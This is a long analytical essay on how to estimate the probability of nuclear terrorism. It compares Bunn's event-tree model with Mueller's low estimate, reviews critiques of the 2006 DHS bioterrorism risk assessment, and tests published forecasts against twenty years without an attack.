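Bunn's model also has no branch for whether anyone notices the theft. Suppose half of all thefts cause an alarm. A group's chance of building a bomb is 60 percent without an alarm and 20 percent with one, and its chance of delivering a finished bomb is 90 percent without an alarm and 50 percent with one. The simple averages are 40 and 70 percent, the same as Bunn's figures. But three-quarters of the groups that finish a bomb caused no alarm, so the chance of delivery given a finished bomb is 80 percent. Using 80 percent instead of 70 raises the estimated ten-year risk from 29 to 33 percent.

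A hidden common factor that affects all the attempts in a decade would have a larger effect on Bunn's estimate, and in the opposite direction. His 5.6 percent per attempt could be an average over two possibilities: a one-in-ten chance that the groups of that decade are good enough to succeed 56 percent of the time, and a nine-in-ten chance that they cannot succeed at all. If they can't, all six attempts fail. The ten-year risk is then

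0.1 × (1 − 0.44^6) = 0.099,

or about 10 percent, a third of Bunn's estimate.

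## Can a terrorist group's choices be given fixed probabilities?

Bunn assigns 30 percent of acquisition attempts to insider theft and gives a group with a working bomb a 70 percent chance of delivering it. The chance of delivery depends mostly on how well borders and police work, but the share of insider thefts depends on which method groups choose. If a group hears that nuclear sites are screening their staff more carefully, it may look for a seller instead, which would make the 30 percent figure too high.

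Critics of step models argue that analysts should derive a terrorist group's choices from what the group wants, knows and can do. The probability that the group picks a certain route would then be an output of the analysis rather than an input.

There is some evidence from conventional terrorism that terrorists switch to other kinds of attack when one becomes harder. Downes and Hobbs cite a study of metal detectors at airports, which found that hijackings fell after the detectors were installed, but terrorists took more hostages and attempted more assassinations. The increase in these attacks killed about as many civilians as the drop in hijackings saved. An analyst who assumed that the rates of other attacks would stay fixed would have wrongly predicted fewer civilian deaths.

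### How switching changes Bunn's estimate

Suppose that better screening of staff halves the success rate of insider theft, from 0.3 to 0.15. If groups go on choosing their routes as before, the chance of acquisition is

0.04 + (0.3 × 0.15) + 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.155.

This is 22.5 percent below the original 0.20. The later stages have not changed, so the per-attempt probability falls by the same proportion, from 5.6 to 4.3 percent.

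Insider theft is now a worse bet than the black market, where Bunn puts the success rate at 0.2. If all the groups that would have used insiders go there instead, the chance of acquisition is

0.04 + (0.6 × 0.2) + 0.01 = 0.17,

and the reduction is only 15 percent. Switching has cost the defenders a third of the benefit.

A defence can even raise the risk. Suppose that diplomacy closes the government route. If the groups' choices are fixed, the chance of acquisition falls by 5 percent, from 0.20 to 0.19. But if the groups that would have approached a government turn to insider theft, and its success rate stays at 0.3, the chance rises to 0.25. This is because those groups have switched from a route that almost never works to the one with the highest success rate.

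These results depend on what else the defence affects. Black-market sellers need stolen material, so tighter security should hurt them too. Bunn lowers the black market's success rate to 0.12 in his own policy example, where both kinds of theft become harder. Insider theft, at 0.15, would then still be the best route, so a group would have no reason to switch.

If Bunn's success rates are right, the probability that an attempt succeeds stays between 1.4 and 8.4 percent whichever routes groups choose, so uncertainty about routes explains almost none of the gap between Bunn's and Mueller's estimates. Whether groups try at all matters more for the annual probability, which falls to zero if none do.

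### The 2006 bioterrorism assessment

The best-known test of this objection concerned biological weapons. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a risk assessment that ranked 28 biological agents by the deaths terrorists might cause with them. At DHS's request, a National Research Council committee of scientists reviewed the method in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008).

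*Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006*, a chapter of the National Academies' review, explains that DHS took its method from reactor safety. The assessment's event tree had 17 stages, beginning with how often terrorists start an attack and what kind of target they choose, and continuing through acquisition, production and transport to the government's detection of the attack. In theory the stages could combine into about a billion paths. The analysts worked through the tree separately for each agent, and the largest of these smaller trees had 192,928 paths.

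Experts, most of them from the contractor, Battelle Memorial Institute, supplied a range of probabilities for every branch, treating the terrorists' decisions in the same way as chance events. A computer then drew 500 sets of probabilities from these ranges and calculated the expected deaths for each set.

The committee objected to DHS asking experts to supply the probabilities of terrorists' actions as inputs. For problems this complex, the committee wrote, these probabilities "should be the outputs of analysis, not required input parameters". To estimate them directly, an expert would have to think through the terrorists' whole decision, including every alternative and its likely result. The committee saw no evidence that the experts had done so.

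It gave the example of scientists discovering that an agent is far more deadly than anyone had thought. Terrorists who want to kill many people should then be more likely to choose that agent, but in the DHS tree the probability of that choice stays the same. The probability would also stay the same if the government bought a vaccine against it and the terrorists found out.

The committee also found plain mathematical errors. One stage allowed for further attacks after a first success. If each further attack has a probability s of succeeding and the series ends at the first failure, the expected number of successful attacks is

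1 + s + s² + s³ + … = 1/(1 − s).

At s = 0.9 this is 10, but the formula in the DHS report gives 1.25, and a corrected version from the contractor gives 91. The committee also doubted the idea behind the formula, because the government would respond to any detected attack, and every probability in the tree would then change. The same doubt applies to calculating the risk of nuclear terrorism over a decade from a constant chance per attempt.

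Some of the tree's complexity was unnecessary. Where the experts were unsure of a probability, DHS used a range, but the committee showed that only the average of the range affects the expected result. For a single branch, an expert torn equally between 10 and 30 percent could simply say 20. Along a path, using averages gives the same result only if the experts' errors at different steps are unrelated.

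Finally, DHS had divided all its results by an undisclosed number so that the risks of the 28 agents added up to one. As a result, a programme that cut the deaths from every agent by two-thirds would not have changed the published figures.

### Small probabilities for each path

Five members of the committee restated the case for a wider audience in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), applying the DHS method to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They argued that experts would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center as a target and airliners as weapons. Multiplying these by the number of deaths would have produced a very small number, and officials would have dismissed the risk.

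That criticism is only partly fair, because an event tree adds up the probabilities of its paths, and the total need not be small just because the probability for one target and one weapon is small. DHS put a typical path at around one in ten billion, given the use of a particular agent. That is even lower than Mueller's product, but there were thousands of such paths to add together.

The error is in how the tree divides the probability among the paths. Suppose there are 200 possible combinations of target and weapon, of which one would kill 3,000 people and the others 10 each. If every combination is equally likely, an attack kills about 25 people on average. If the attackers look for the worst combination and find it, the attack kills 3,000. Spreading the probability evenly would then understate the expected deaths by a factor of 120, even if the estimated chance of an attack is right.

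### What the committee proposed

The National Academies committee pointed out in its interim report that event trees were not designed to model intelligent adversaries. Its final report, *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment and Adding Risk Management*, described three alternatives. The simplest keeps the tree and the probabilities of chance events, but assumes that at each terrorist decision the attacker chooses the branch with the most expected damage.

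In the second, the government first invests in defences that the attacker can see, the attacker chooses the most damaging response, and the government then limits the damage with what it has already bought. The third uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on one another. It solves the contest many times with randomly varied damage figures and records how often each choice is best.

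Such models can produce probabilities. In an example with invented numbers, a government has two stores of nuclear material and one guard team, and a group can attack only one store.

| | Chance of theft if guarded | Chance of theft if unguarded |
|---|---|---|
| Store A | 10 percent | 60 percent |
| Store B | 10 percent | 30 percent |

If the group can see the guards, the government should put them at A. The group then goes to B and has a 30 percent chance of success. If the government can hide where the guards are, it does better by placing them at random, with a five-sevenths chance of guarding A. The group's chance of success is then about 24 percent at either store. The group's best plan is to attack A only two-sevenths of the time, even though A is the easier target, because the guards are usually there. An expert asked to guess the probability of an attack on A could easily get this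 wrong.

The committee recommended that DHS use models of this kind, publish its calculations and submit to an independent panel. It also advised against basing any decision on the existing assessment until DHS had corrected it. It extended this warning to chemical and "radioactive" threats, and defined "radioactive" to include nuclear explosions. The wider warning had practical importance because a presidential directive had called for a single assessment of biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks.

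DHS replied in *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report on the 2006 Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, promising to adopt the recommendations it considered credible and substantiated. DHS had by then revised its assessment, but Parnell and his co-authors wrote that none of the changes affected the committee's findings.

The proposed models have a narrower scope than Bunn's. The committee wanted DHS to delete the stage that estimated how often terrorists would attack, so the results would describe the damage if someone attacked, but not the chance of an attack in a given year. The models would also be deliberately pessimistic, because they assume an attacker who knows the defences and makes the most damaging choice. That is useful for deciding which weakness to fix first, but it does not help a government decide how much to spend on nuclear terrorism as opposed to floods, which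 requires some estimate of how often each will happen.

### Cox, Ezell and the meaning of a threat probability

In the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2008, the risk analyst Tony Cox similarly criticised the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, which American programmes used to rank sites for protection. Threat is the probability that someone attacks a site, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the damage if it does. Cox objected that the formula ignores correlations between the three factors, and that scores for separate sites cannot show how best to divide a budget among them.

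In an invented example of the problem with correlation, a country has ten stores of nuclear material. A thief would have a 50 percent chance of success at one of them and a 2 percent chance at each of the others, but the analyst does not know which is the weak one. If the analyst expects one attack and has no reason to think any store is a more likely target, each has a threat of 10 percent, and the formula gives a total chance of theft of 6.8 percent. But a group that scouts the stores first will attack the weak one and have a 50 percent chance of success.

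The formula can also mislead decisions about security spending. If two storage sites are equally weak and a group will attack whichever is weaker, strengthening only one does not reduce the risk. Under the formula, it would appear to provide half the benefit of strengthening both.

In *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended the use of probabilities for terrorist actions. They argued that every probability depends on what the analyst knows, whether it concerns terrorists, storms or machinery. An expert who cannot predict a group's choice can still state how likely each option seems. In their view, expected damage remained a useful first indicator of risk.

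Cox and Gerald Brown, a member of the National Research Council committee, replied in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). They called the use of traditional reactor-style methods for terrorism "unjustified in general". Their main reason was that terrorists can research their options before acting, so they may act on information the analyst lacks.

Both sides have a point in the example of the ten stores. As Ezell and his colleagues would say, the analyst is right to give each store a 10 percent chance of attack, because the analyst can't tell the stores apart. But it is a mistake to multiply that figure by the average vulnerability. If the group scouts first, an attack on a store is evidence that the store is weak, and the chance of success given an attack is 50 percent. The chain rule gives the right answer as long as the analyst allows for what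 the group will know. Cox and Brown's objection is harder to answer when the analyst has no idea how much the group knows.

### Deriving probabilities from the attacker's aims

Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Seth Guikema proposed a compromise in 2002. Their model includes the aims of both the terrorists and the United States. The analyst estimates how attractive each option looks to the terrorists, given their beliefs, and makes its probability proportional to its attractiveness. If a defence makes one option less attractive, that option's probability falls and the others' probabilities rise.

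The table applies this rule to Bunn's four routes, judging each route's attractiveness only by its success rate. It compares the result with those from three other assumptions about how groups choose.

| How groups choose a route | Chance of acquisition now | After halving insider theft | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunn's fixed shares | 20 percent | 15.5 percent | 22.5 percent |
| Insider groups move to the black market | 20 percent | 17 percent | 15 percent |
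| In proportion to success rates | 23 percent | 17.5 percent | 24 percent |
| Always the best route | 30 percent | 20 percent | 33 percent |

The policy looks better if the attacker is assumed to be fully calculating than if each route is given a fixed probability. A fully calculating attacker would use insider theft every time, so security against insider theft does the most good. Once the success rate of insider theft falls below 20 percent, however, the attacker switches to another route, and further improvement has no benefit.

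Under the proportional rule, closing the insider route completely oddly leaves an 18.3 percent chance of acquisition, which is higher than if the route's success rate were only halved. This is because some groups that would have wasted attempts on a poor route choose better ones instead. The rule also has groups knowingly choosing bad options. A group that knew the success rates and cared only about success would never approach a government with a 5 percent chance of succeeding. Bunn's shares must therefore reflect ignorance, different opportunities or other aims.

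Levine (2012) dealt with this by assuming that the attacker always picks the best option but that the analyst does not know exactly what the attacker values. Suppose that a group weighs success against exposure to the police and scores each route as

success rate − w × chance of exposure,

where w measures its caution. In this invented case, insider theft has a 30 percent chance of success and a 50 percent chance of exposure, and the black market has 20 and 30 percent. The group prefers insider theft if w is below 0.5. If the analyst thinks that w could equally well be anything from 0 to 1, the probability that the group chooses insider theft is 50 percent. If better security lowers the success rate of insider theft to 25 percent, the group prefers it only when w is below 0.25, and the probability falls to 25 percent.

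Levine's probabilities come from an analysis, as the committee demanded, and can go into an ordinary event tree. But the analyst still has to guess how cautious a group is, which is a guess about what the group wants rather than what it will do. That guess is easier to reuse when a government adds guards, because a group's caution should change less than its plans.

### Nuclear terrorism as a "virtual risk"

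Downes and Hobbs doubt that any method can produce a meaningful probability. They borrow three classes of risk from the geographer John Adams. People perceive some risks directly and react by instinct, such as by pulling a hand away from something hot. Other risks, such as cholera, are visible only through science, and scientists have plenty of data on them. For the third class, virtual risks, the data are so poor that experts fall back on their convictions and disagree. Downes and Hobbs give an invasion by hostile aliens as an example and put nuclear terrorism in the same class.

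Their argument depends on what they call the knowledge gap, the distance between the event an analyst is judging and the events whose frequencies are known. Training can help experts express their beliefs as consistent probabilities, but it cannot narrow the gap because it doesn't supply the missing information about the world. They point out that the international database of nuclear incidents relies on voluntary reports. Terrorists' own statements are also ambiguous. Some analysts take threats to use nuclear weapons seriously, and others regard them as rhetoric.

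Downes and Hobbs make three objections to event trees. The first is that terrorists adapt. Downes and Hobbs give the example of radiation detectors at borders, which governments sometimes unveil with public ceremonies. Suppose detectors catch 90 percent of the material that passes them and cover half of all crossings. Smugglers who choose a crossing at random lose 45 percent of their loads, but smugglers who know where the detectors are can avoid them and lose nothing. Engineers can measure the 90 percent, but the loss rate also depends on what smugglers know and whether the crossings without detectors suit them.

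Their second objection applies the committee's point about inputs and outputs to Bunn. To say how likely a group is to try the black market, an analyst must already understand its overall strategy, which the model should help to discover. This is a strong objection to the shares of attempts that Bunn gives to his four routes. It is weaker against his 0.4 probability for building a bomb, which depends mainly on skill, equipment and secrecy.

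The third objection is that event trees are too simple, because they put actions in a fixed order and treat all groups alike. Downes and Hobbs cite Senator Lugar's survey, in which three-quarters of the experts named the black market as the most likely route to nuclear material. They call the figure meaningless as a description of terrorists, since nobody told the experts which group to consider. An analyst can partly meet this objection by drawing a separate tree for each kind of group, but would then need more numbers.

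Even so, Downes and Hobbs want analysts to keep building models. They credit Bunn's model with directing attention to the options open to terrorists and the policies that might block each one. They suggest treating an event tree as a list of decisions and studying each decision by whatever method suits it. For example, research on other illegal markets could inform the part about buying nuclear material. In the state-transition models they recommend, the probabilities could also change with the government's policy. But they warn that any mathematical model can hide important features of the problem by leaving them out.

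### Does the argument exclude every number?

Downes and Hobbs call attempts to quantify a virtual risk "ungrounded numerical speculation". Taken literally, this would rule out rough figures as well as precise ones. Their reasoning supports a weaker conclusion, because the knowledge gap is a matter of degree and they do not say how large it must be before numbers become useless.

The comparison with aliens also goes too far. Nobody knows whether hostile aliens exist, whereas Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear weapons, and thieves have stolen small amounts of nuclear material. Most of the wide spread in published estimates comes from the length of Mueller's list rather than from disagreement about facts, though Downes and Hobbs treat it as a sign of how little anyone knows.

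An estimate for one step is enough to set an upper limit on the probability of an explosion, because an explosion cannot be more likely than any step it requires. Someone who believes that at most one attempt in ten would obtain enough material must also believe that at most one in ten would end in an explosion, however little they know about the later steps. A lower limit is harder to set because it requires an estimate for every step.

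A government's spending on prevention can imply a judgement about the probability of an attack, even if no official states a number. Suppose a government spends $1 billion a year on a programme that would halve the risk, and uses Bunn's figure of $4 trillion for the cost of an attack. The programme is worth its price only if the annual probability of an attack is at least one in 2,000. If the government funds the programme on those grounds, it has accepted that the probability is at least that high.

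A very wide range of probabilities can still support a decision. An analyst might consider every order of magnitude between one in 10,000 and one in ten equally plausible for the coming decade. The average of those probabilities is about 1.4 percent. Extending the range down to one in ten billion lowers the average only to about 0.5 percent, because the average depends mostly on the top of the range. Analysts would then argue about whether one in ten is a reasonable upper limit, which is a more manageable question than the exact probability. The choice of range is still subjective, however, and Downes and Hobbs could fairly object to anyone who presented 1.4 percent as a measurement.

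The case against fixed probabilities is strongest when the figures are precise. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Baxter, Booker and Scouras, 2024) collects examples of how other writers used the Lugar survey. News reports repeated the survey's average answer, a 29 percent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. The median answer was 20 percent, and the question covered attacks by governments as well as terrorists, although most respondents thought terrorists were more likely to carry one out.

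In one of the collection's papers, Edieal Pinker noted that 62 percent of the experts gave answers between 10 and 50 percent, a range wide enough to justify a fivefold difference in spending. Pinker advised analysts to look for conclusions that do not depend much on particular values.

One conclusion about Bunn's routes passes this test and another fails. Halving insider theft's chance of success lowers the chance of acquisition by 15 to 33 percent under all four assumptions in the table, because no other route was as likely to succeed as insider theft had been. Closing the government route might lower the chance of acquisition by 5 percent or raise it by 25, depending on which routes the groups turn to instead. An analyst could recommend the first policy without knowing how groups choose, but would need to know that before recommending the second.

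## How far should either estimate be trusted after twenty years without an attack?

No terrorist nuclear explosion has happened in the twenty years since Bunn published his model in 2006, which is some evidence against his estimate of 3.4 percent a year. The absence of an attack fits Mueller's odds, but it would fit odds a hundred thousand times higher just as well. The argument behind a figure as low as one in 3.5 billion is also much more likely than that to contain a mistake, and more years without an attack would not remove this problem.

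### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. They point out that this is really a conditional probability, since it holds only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

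In their example, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The second term is then one in a million, so the real risk is about a thousand times the reported one. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. One such flaw is model error, which means that the structure of the estimate is wrong, whatever numbers go into it.

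Ord and colleagues think an error rate of one in a thousand is optimistic. They cite a statistical study of biomedical papers, which estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Journals retract only papers with serious and noticeable flaws, so the true rate of error is higher. The literature on nuclear terrorism also contains errors, such as the mistake in Bunn's counterterrorism example.

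An argument can fail in its background theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the calculation. Nobody disputes the theory of probability, and Mueller's calculation is just one number raised to the twentieth power, so the weak point is his model. Allowing three tries at each barrier raised his result to one in 1,100, and a reader who gives that version of the model even a small chance of being right cannot keep the original figure.

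Ord and his co-authors test their method on a safety study for a particle collider at Brookhaven, New York. Physicists had estimated that the collider had a chance of less than two in a billion per year of operation of creating a form of matter that would destroy the planet. The physicists' argument took about thirty steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent, more than a million times the estimated risk.

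The study was flawed because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be around to observe the alternative. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion a year, lower than the original. A flaw in a reassuring argument therefore doesn't show that the danger is real. The result depends heavily on P(X given not A), which Ord and his co-authors call the hardest term to estimate.

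### How much weight should Bunn's figure get?

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that Bunn's per-attempt probability is right and a 99 percent chance that Mueller's is. The combined figure is

0.01 × 0.056 + 0.99 × (1 in 3.5 billion) = 0.00056,

or about one in 1,800. Mueller's odds contribute almost nothing to it, although they have 99 percent of the weight. With Bunn's 0.6 attempts a year and his $4 trillion for the cost of an attack, this mixture implies an annual risk of about one in 3,000 and an expected loss of about $1.3 billion a year.

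A defender of Mueller can reply that the 1 percent has determined the answer, and that nobody measured it.

| Chance that Bunn's figure is right | Combined chance of success per attempt |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1 in 180 |
| 1 percent | 1 in 1,800 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 18,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 18 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 2.9 billion |

The reply is correct, but it doesn't justify Mueller's estimate of one in 3.5 billion. To keep the combined figure within a factor of two of that estimate, an analyst would have to assign Bunn's estimate less than about a one in 195 million chance of being right. Hardly anyone could justify such confidence with so little data.

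The reply is stronger as an objection to treating Bunn's model as the only alternative to Mueller's. If Mueller is wrong, the true figure may lie between his estimate and Bunn's. The hypothetical sceptic in an earlier section, who used three stages, put the chance of success at one in 6,000. Assigning the 1 percent weight to that estimate instead of Bunn's lowers the combined figure to one in 600,000.

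Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a blog post about other high-stakes claims, objects to assigning "nontrivial" probabilities to implausible claims without new evidence, and says such claims need extensive argument first. This objection is weaker against Bunn than against someone who chose 1 percent only because it sounds modest, because Bunn argued for his inputs and two groups are known to have tried to get a bomb. He gives the least support for the 40 percent chance of building one, so a reader who doubts that figure has a reason to give his model less weight.

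Extra uncertainty tends to raise an extremely low estimate, because almost any alternative is higher. In general, as Ord and his co-authors agree, it could just as well lower an estimate as raise it. Bunn's 5.6 percent is much less sensitive to such uncertainty. A 10 percent chance that Mueller is right lowers it only to 5.0 percent, and an even chance lowers it to 2.8 percent.

An analyst could avoid this asymmetry by using a weighted geometric mean instead of an ordinary weighted average. With weights of 99 and 1 percent, that gives about one in 2.9 billion. This may be a reasonable compromise between two experts, but it is not the probability of an explosion, because a 1 percent chance that attempts succeed 5.6 percent of the time makes the overall chance at least about one in 1,800.

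Some tiny probabilities can be trusted. Lottery organisers can rely on odds below one in a million because they know how the draw works and can check it against many results. An estimate also becomes more reliable when separate arguments support it. A safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider gave three reasons not to fear black holes, each of which would still apply if the earlier ones failed. Mueller also has separate evidence, but none of it could establish odds of one in billions.

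### Testing the figures against the record

Baxter and colleagues confirmed in 2024 that no nuclear attack had occurred since 2005, and a terrorist nuclear explosion in the two years since then would be widely known. If the annual probability of an attack is a constant P, the chance of twenty years without one is (1 − P)^20.

*Nuclear Terrorism: Did We Beat the Odds or Change Them?* (Allison, 2018) includes one of the higher figures to test, a risk of 10 percent a year. A chart in the paper shows this risk accumulating to 99.5 percent over fifty years. It illustrates the reasoning of the investor Warren Buffett, who thought an attack virtually inevitable and barred his companies from insuring against one.

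| Estimate | Annual probability | Chance of no attack in twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| Garwin's higher figure | 20 percent | 1 percent |
| Allison's chart | 10 percent | 12 percent |
| Allison's forecast of 51 percent a decade | 7 percent | 24 percent |
| Bunn | 3.4 percent | 50 percent |
| Lewis | 2 percent | 67 percent |
| Bunn, with lower success rates | 0.8 percent | 84 percent |
| Mueller, at Bunn's rate of attempts | 1 in 5.8 billion | almost 100 percent |

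Twenty years without an attack rule out a constant risk above about 14 percent a year, by the usual 5 percent statistical standard. That excludes Garwin's estimate of 20 percent, even though he counted only American and European cities. Bunn's estimate of 3.4 percent is easily consistent with the record, because at that rate twenty years would pass without an attack about half the time.

The record can still shift belief from one estimate to another. Suppose an analyst in 2006 had thought Bunn and Mueller equally likely to be right. Bunn's model gave the next twenty years a 50 percent chance of passing without an attack, and Mueller's gave them nearly 100 percent. The probability that Bunn is right is now

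(0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3.

The combined risk is a third of 3.4 percent, or about 1.1 percent a year, down from 1.7 percent at the start. The years before 2006 should not count again, because Bunn already knew about them when he chose his numbers.

Bunn's one-third share depends on the starting shares and on comparing only two models. If the invented sceptic is added and all three start with equal shares, Bunn's share falls to 20 percent and the combined risk to 0.7 percent a year. The record doesn't help an analyst choose between the sceptic and Mueller, because both expected no attack. Even with only Bunn and Mueller in the comparison, Bunn's share would fall from a half to 1 percent only after about 133 years without an attack.

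### Attempts and seizures since 2006

The absence of nuclear explosions is evidence about the chance of success only if groups have been trying. Bunn's rate implies about twelve acquisition attempts in twenty years. It allows for up to two-thirds of them going unnoticed, so at least four should have come to light.

The known incidents fall short of that. Allison reports that Belgian police found that Islamic State members involved in the 2015 attacks had surveillance footage of a nuclear research facility. He calls this suggestive, but the news report he cites describes a plot to make a dirty bomb, which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The 2007 break-in at Pelindaba is also ambiguous. CBS News' *Nuclear Attack a Ticking Time Bomb, Experts Warn*, from 2010, mentions intelligence that al-Qaeda operatives had negotiated with an alleged Pakistani expert for objects they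 thought were nuclear bombs, but gives no date for the talks.

If these are the strongest candidates, 0.6 attempts a year was probably too high for this period. A lower rate reduces the annual risk, but so few attempts barely test the probability that any one of them succeeds. If there were only two, the chance that both would fail is 89 percent by Bunn's estimate. Twenty years without an attack would then mainly be evidence that groups rarely try rather than that they would fail.

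Seizures of nuclear material offer some evidence about supply. By 2010, according to CBS News, the International Atomic Energy Agency had recorded more than 18 incidents of theft or unauthorised possession of plutonium or HEU in about two decades. Bunn had cited 18 two years earlier, so the total had barely changed. This is hard to interpret because the total depends on both the number of thefts and the share that the authorities discover. Ten thefts with a 30 percent chance of discovery would produce three recorded cases on average, the same as five thefts with a 60 percent chance.

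### Did the odds change?

In a 2018 article, Allison asks whether the world had been lucky or had made an attack less likely. There is considerable evidence of a real improvement. The number of countries with material usable in a weapon fell from 52 in 1991 to 38 in 2009 and 24 in 2016. Governments closed more than fifty civilian research reactors that used HEU, or converted them to safer fuel. Ukraine gave up the last of its weapons-usable material in 2012, two years before armed groups seized government buildings in the east of the country. The United States and its allies also killed or captured much of al-Qaeda's leadership and drove Islamic State from most of its territory.

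Such changes affect what the quiet years can show. Suppose Bunn was right in 2006, but after ten years the risk fell from 29 percent a decade to 14, the figure he calculated for better site security. The chance of no attack in either decade is

0.71 × 0.86 = 0.61.

If security has improved, Bunn's original estimate is slightly more believable, but the danger today is smaller. With the risk in Bunn's model now halved, an analyst who began with equal belief in Bunn's and Mueller's estimates would give Bunn's 38 percent instead of 33, and the combined risk today would be about 0.6 percent a year.

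Allison weighs the improvements against North Korea's growing arsenal, Pakistan's small battlefield weapons, new offshoots of al-Qaeda, and the end of most American and Russian cooperation on nuclear security after Russia's 2014 invasion of Ukraine. He concludes that "we have been running faster" but also "falling further behind", and says this is a gut judgment.

Bunn's model can roughly compare some of the items. If North Korea's willingness to sell tripled the success rate of the government route, from 5 to 15 percent, the ten-year risk would rise from 29 to 32 percent. Halving the success rates of outsider and insider theft would instead lower it to 21 percent. On these assumptions, the improvements reduce the risk by more than North Korea increases it. But the loss of Russian cooperation and the spread of small nuclear weapons in Pakistan could make theft easier again, and Allison doesn't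 estimate by how much.

### Allison's two forecasts

Allison arrived at his probabilities without multiplying steps. In 2004 he wrote that an attack in the decade ahead was "more likely than not" on the current path. In 2018 he said he had meant an attack anywhere in the world, but Mueller, in a later chapter for the Cato Institute, quotes a sentence from the book that refers to an attack "on America". That is a stronger claim, because an attack on one country cannot be more likely than an attack anywhere.

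Allison bet $51 against colleagues' $49 that an act of nuclear terrorism would occur before the end of 2014, and lost. In 2018 he renewed the forecast, putting the odds of an attack before the end of 2024 at 51 percent or higher, but again none occurred.

Allison had defended the first forecast by comparing it to a coin with a 51 percent chance of heads. One toss that lands tails is very little evidence about the coin, and he argued that it would take a lifetime of decades without an attack to prove him wrong. This is roughly right for a formal test, since under his odds the chance of no attack falls below 5 percent only after five decades. But a forecast can become much less believable well before it is refuted. An analyst who began with equal belief in Allison's odds and Mueller's would put the chance that Allison's were correct at 33 percent after the first decade without an attack and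 19 percent after the second.

Allison's 2004 forecast was also conditional on governments taking no major new precautions, and they took many. His 2018 forecast is a better test because he made it after weighing the precautions already in place. Mueller also cites a failed forecast from 1995, when Allison saw "every reason to anticipate" nuclear terrorism against American targets before the decade was out, unless governments adopted a determined programme of action. In 2018, Allison conceded that he might have slipped from analysis into advocacy.

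### What the Lugar survey asked

For *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, Lugar (2005) surveyed 85 of the 132 experts he had invited. He asked for the probability of "an attack involving a nuclear explosion occurring somewhere in the world" within ten years. The 79 answers had a mean of 29.2 percent and a median of 20 percent, equivalent to about 3.4 and 2.2 percent a year.

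Later writers changed what was being estimated. Baxter and colleagues quote Edieal Pinker, who described it as the chance of an attack on the United States. They also quote a headline that announced a 70 percent chance of "a nuclear terrorist act", although Lugar's rough figure of 70 percent covered any nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack.

The original question also covers attacks by governments, so the experts' mean estimate for terrorism alone was probably lower than 29.2 percent, by an unknown amount. Multiplying 29.2 by 0.79, the share of respondents who thought terrorists were the more likely attackers, would not give the risk of terrorism, because that share counts someone who thought terrorists only slightly more likely than governments the same as someone who was certain. The match between 29.2 percent and Bunn's 29 percent, which covers only terrorism, is therefore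 weaker support for his model than it looks.

Four respondents who said that an attack was certain also raised the mean, which would have been about 25 percent without them. The published chart puts all answers above zero and below 10 percent in one column, so an expert who agreed with Mueller would appear alongside one who said 9 percent. Baxter and colleagues complain that this hides the very low answers.

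The same experts also estimated how many countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and those estimates are easier to check. Of the 77 who gave an estimate for the next ten years, 69 said at least two, as did 60 of the 63 who gave one for the next twenty. Only North Korea has acquired nuclear weapons since, and some would say that it already had one in 2005. This is a reason to suspect that the group overestimated nuclear dangers generally, although its members may have shared a mistaken belief about governments that did not affect their view of terrorists.

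Carl Bialik argued in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2005 that arms experts have a natural bias toward overstating risk, because a greater danger makes their expertise more valuable. Lugar wanted to draw attention to the problem and said his survey was not a scientific poll. His staff chose whom to invite, and Allison was among those who replied, so the survey is not an independent check on Allison's forecast.

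Lugar's figure of 70 percent for any of the four kinds of attack also illustrates the problem of independence. The mean ten-year estimates were 29.2 percent for a nuclear attack, 32.6 for a biological one, 30.5 for a chemical one and 39.8 for a radiological one. If the four were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − (0.708 × 0.674 × 0.695 × 0.602) = 0.80.

Lugar rightly warned against this calculation, because in a world where terrorists can mount one kind of attack, they can probably mount others. But he did not explain how he reached 70 percent, and Baxter and colleagues could not reproduce that figure. They report that none of the four kinds of attack had occurred by 2024.

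### Later opinions

In Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009), one of Lugar's respondents called the five-year forecasts pessimistic shortly before they expired. The mean estimate for a nuclear attack within five years had been 16.4 percent, so even by that forecast, five years without one was the more likely outcome.

In a survey from late 2009, the Pew Research Center (2010) found that 61 percent of members of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy organisation, thought an attack on the United States with a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon was a greater danger than ten years earlier. Among the public, 52 percent agreed. These answers show only whether people thought the danger had grown, so someone who thought the risk had risen from one in a million to two in a million would have given the same answer as someone who feared an attack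 within the year.

In 2010, CBS News reported that experts put the chance of a nuclear detonation in the next ten years, including one in a war between states, between 10 and 30 percent. Bunn told CBS that a nuclear bomb was "at the high end of plausibility" for a terrorist group.

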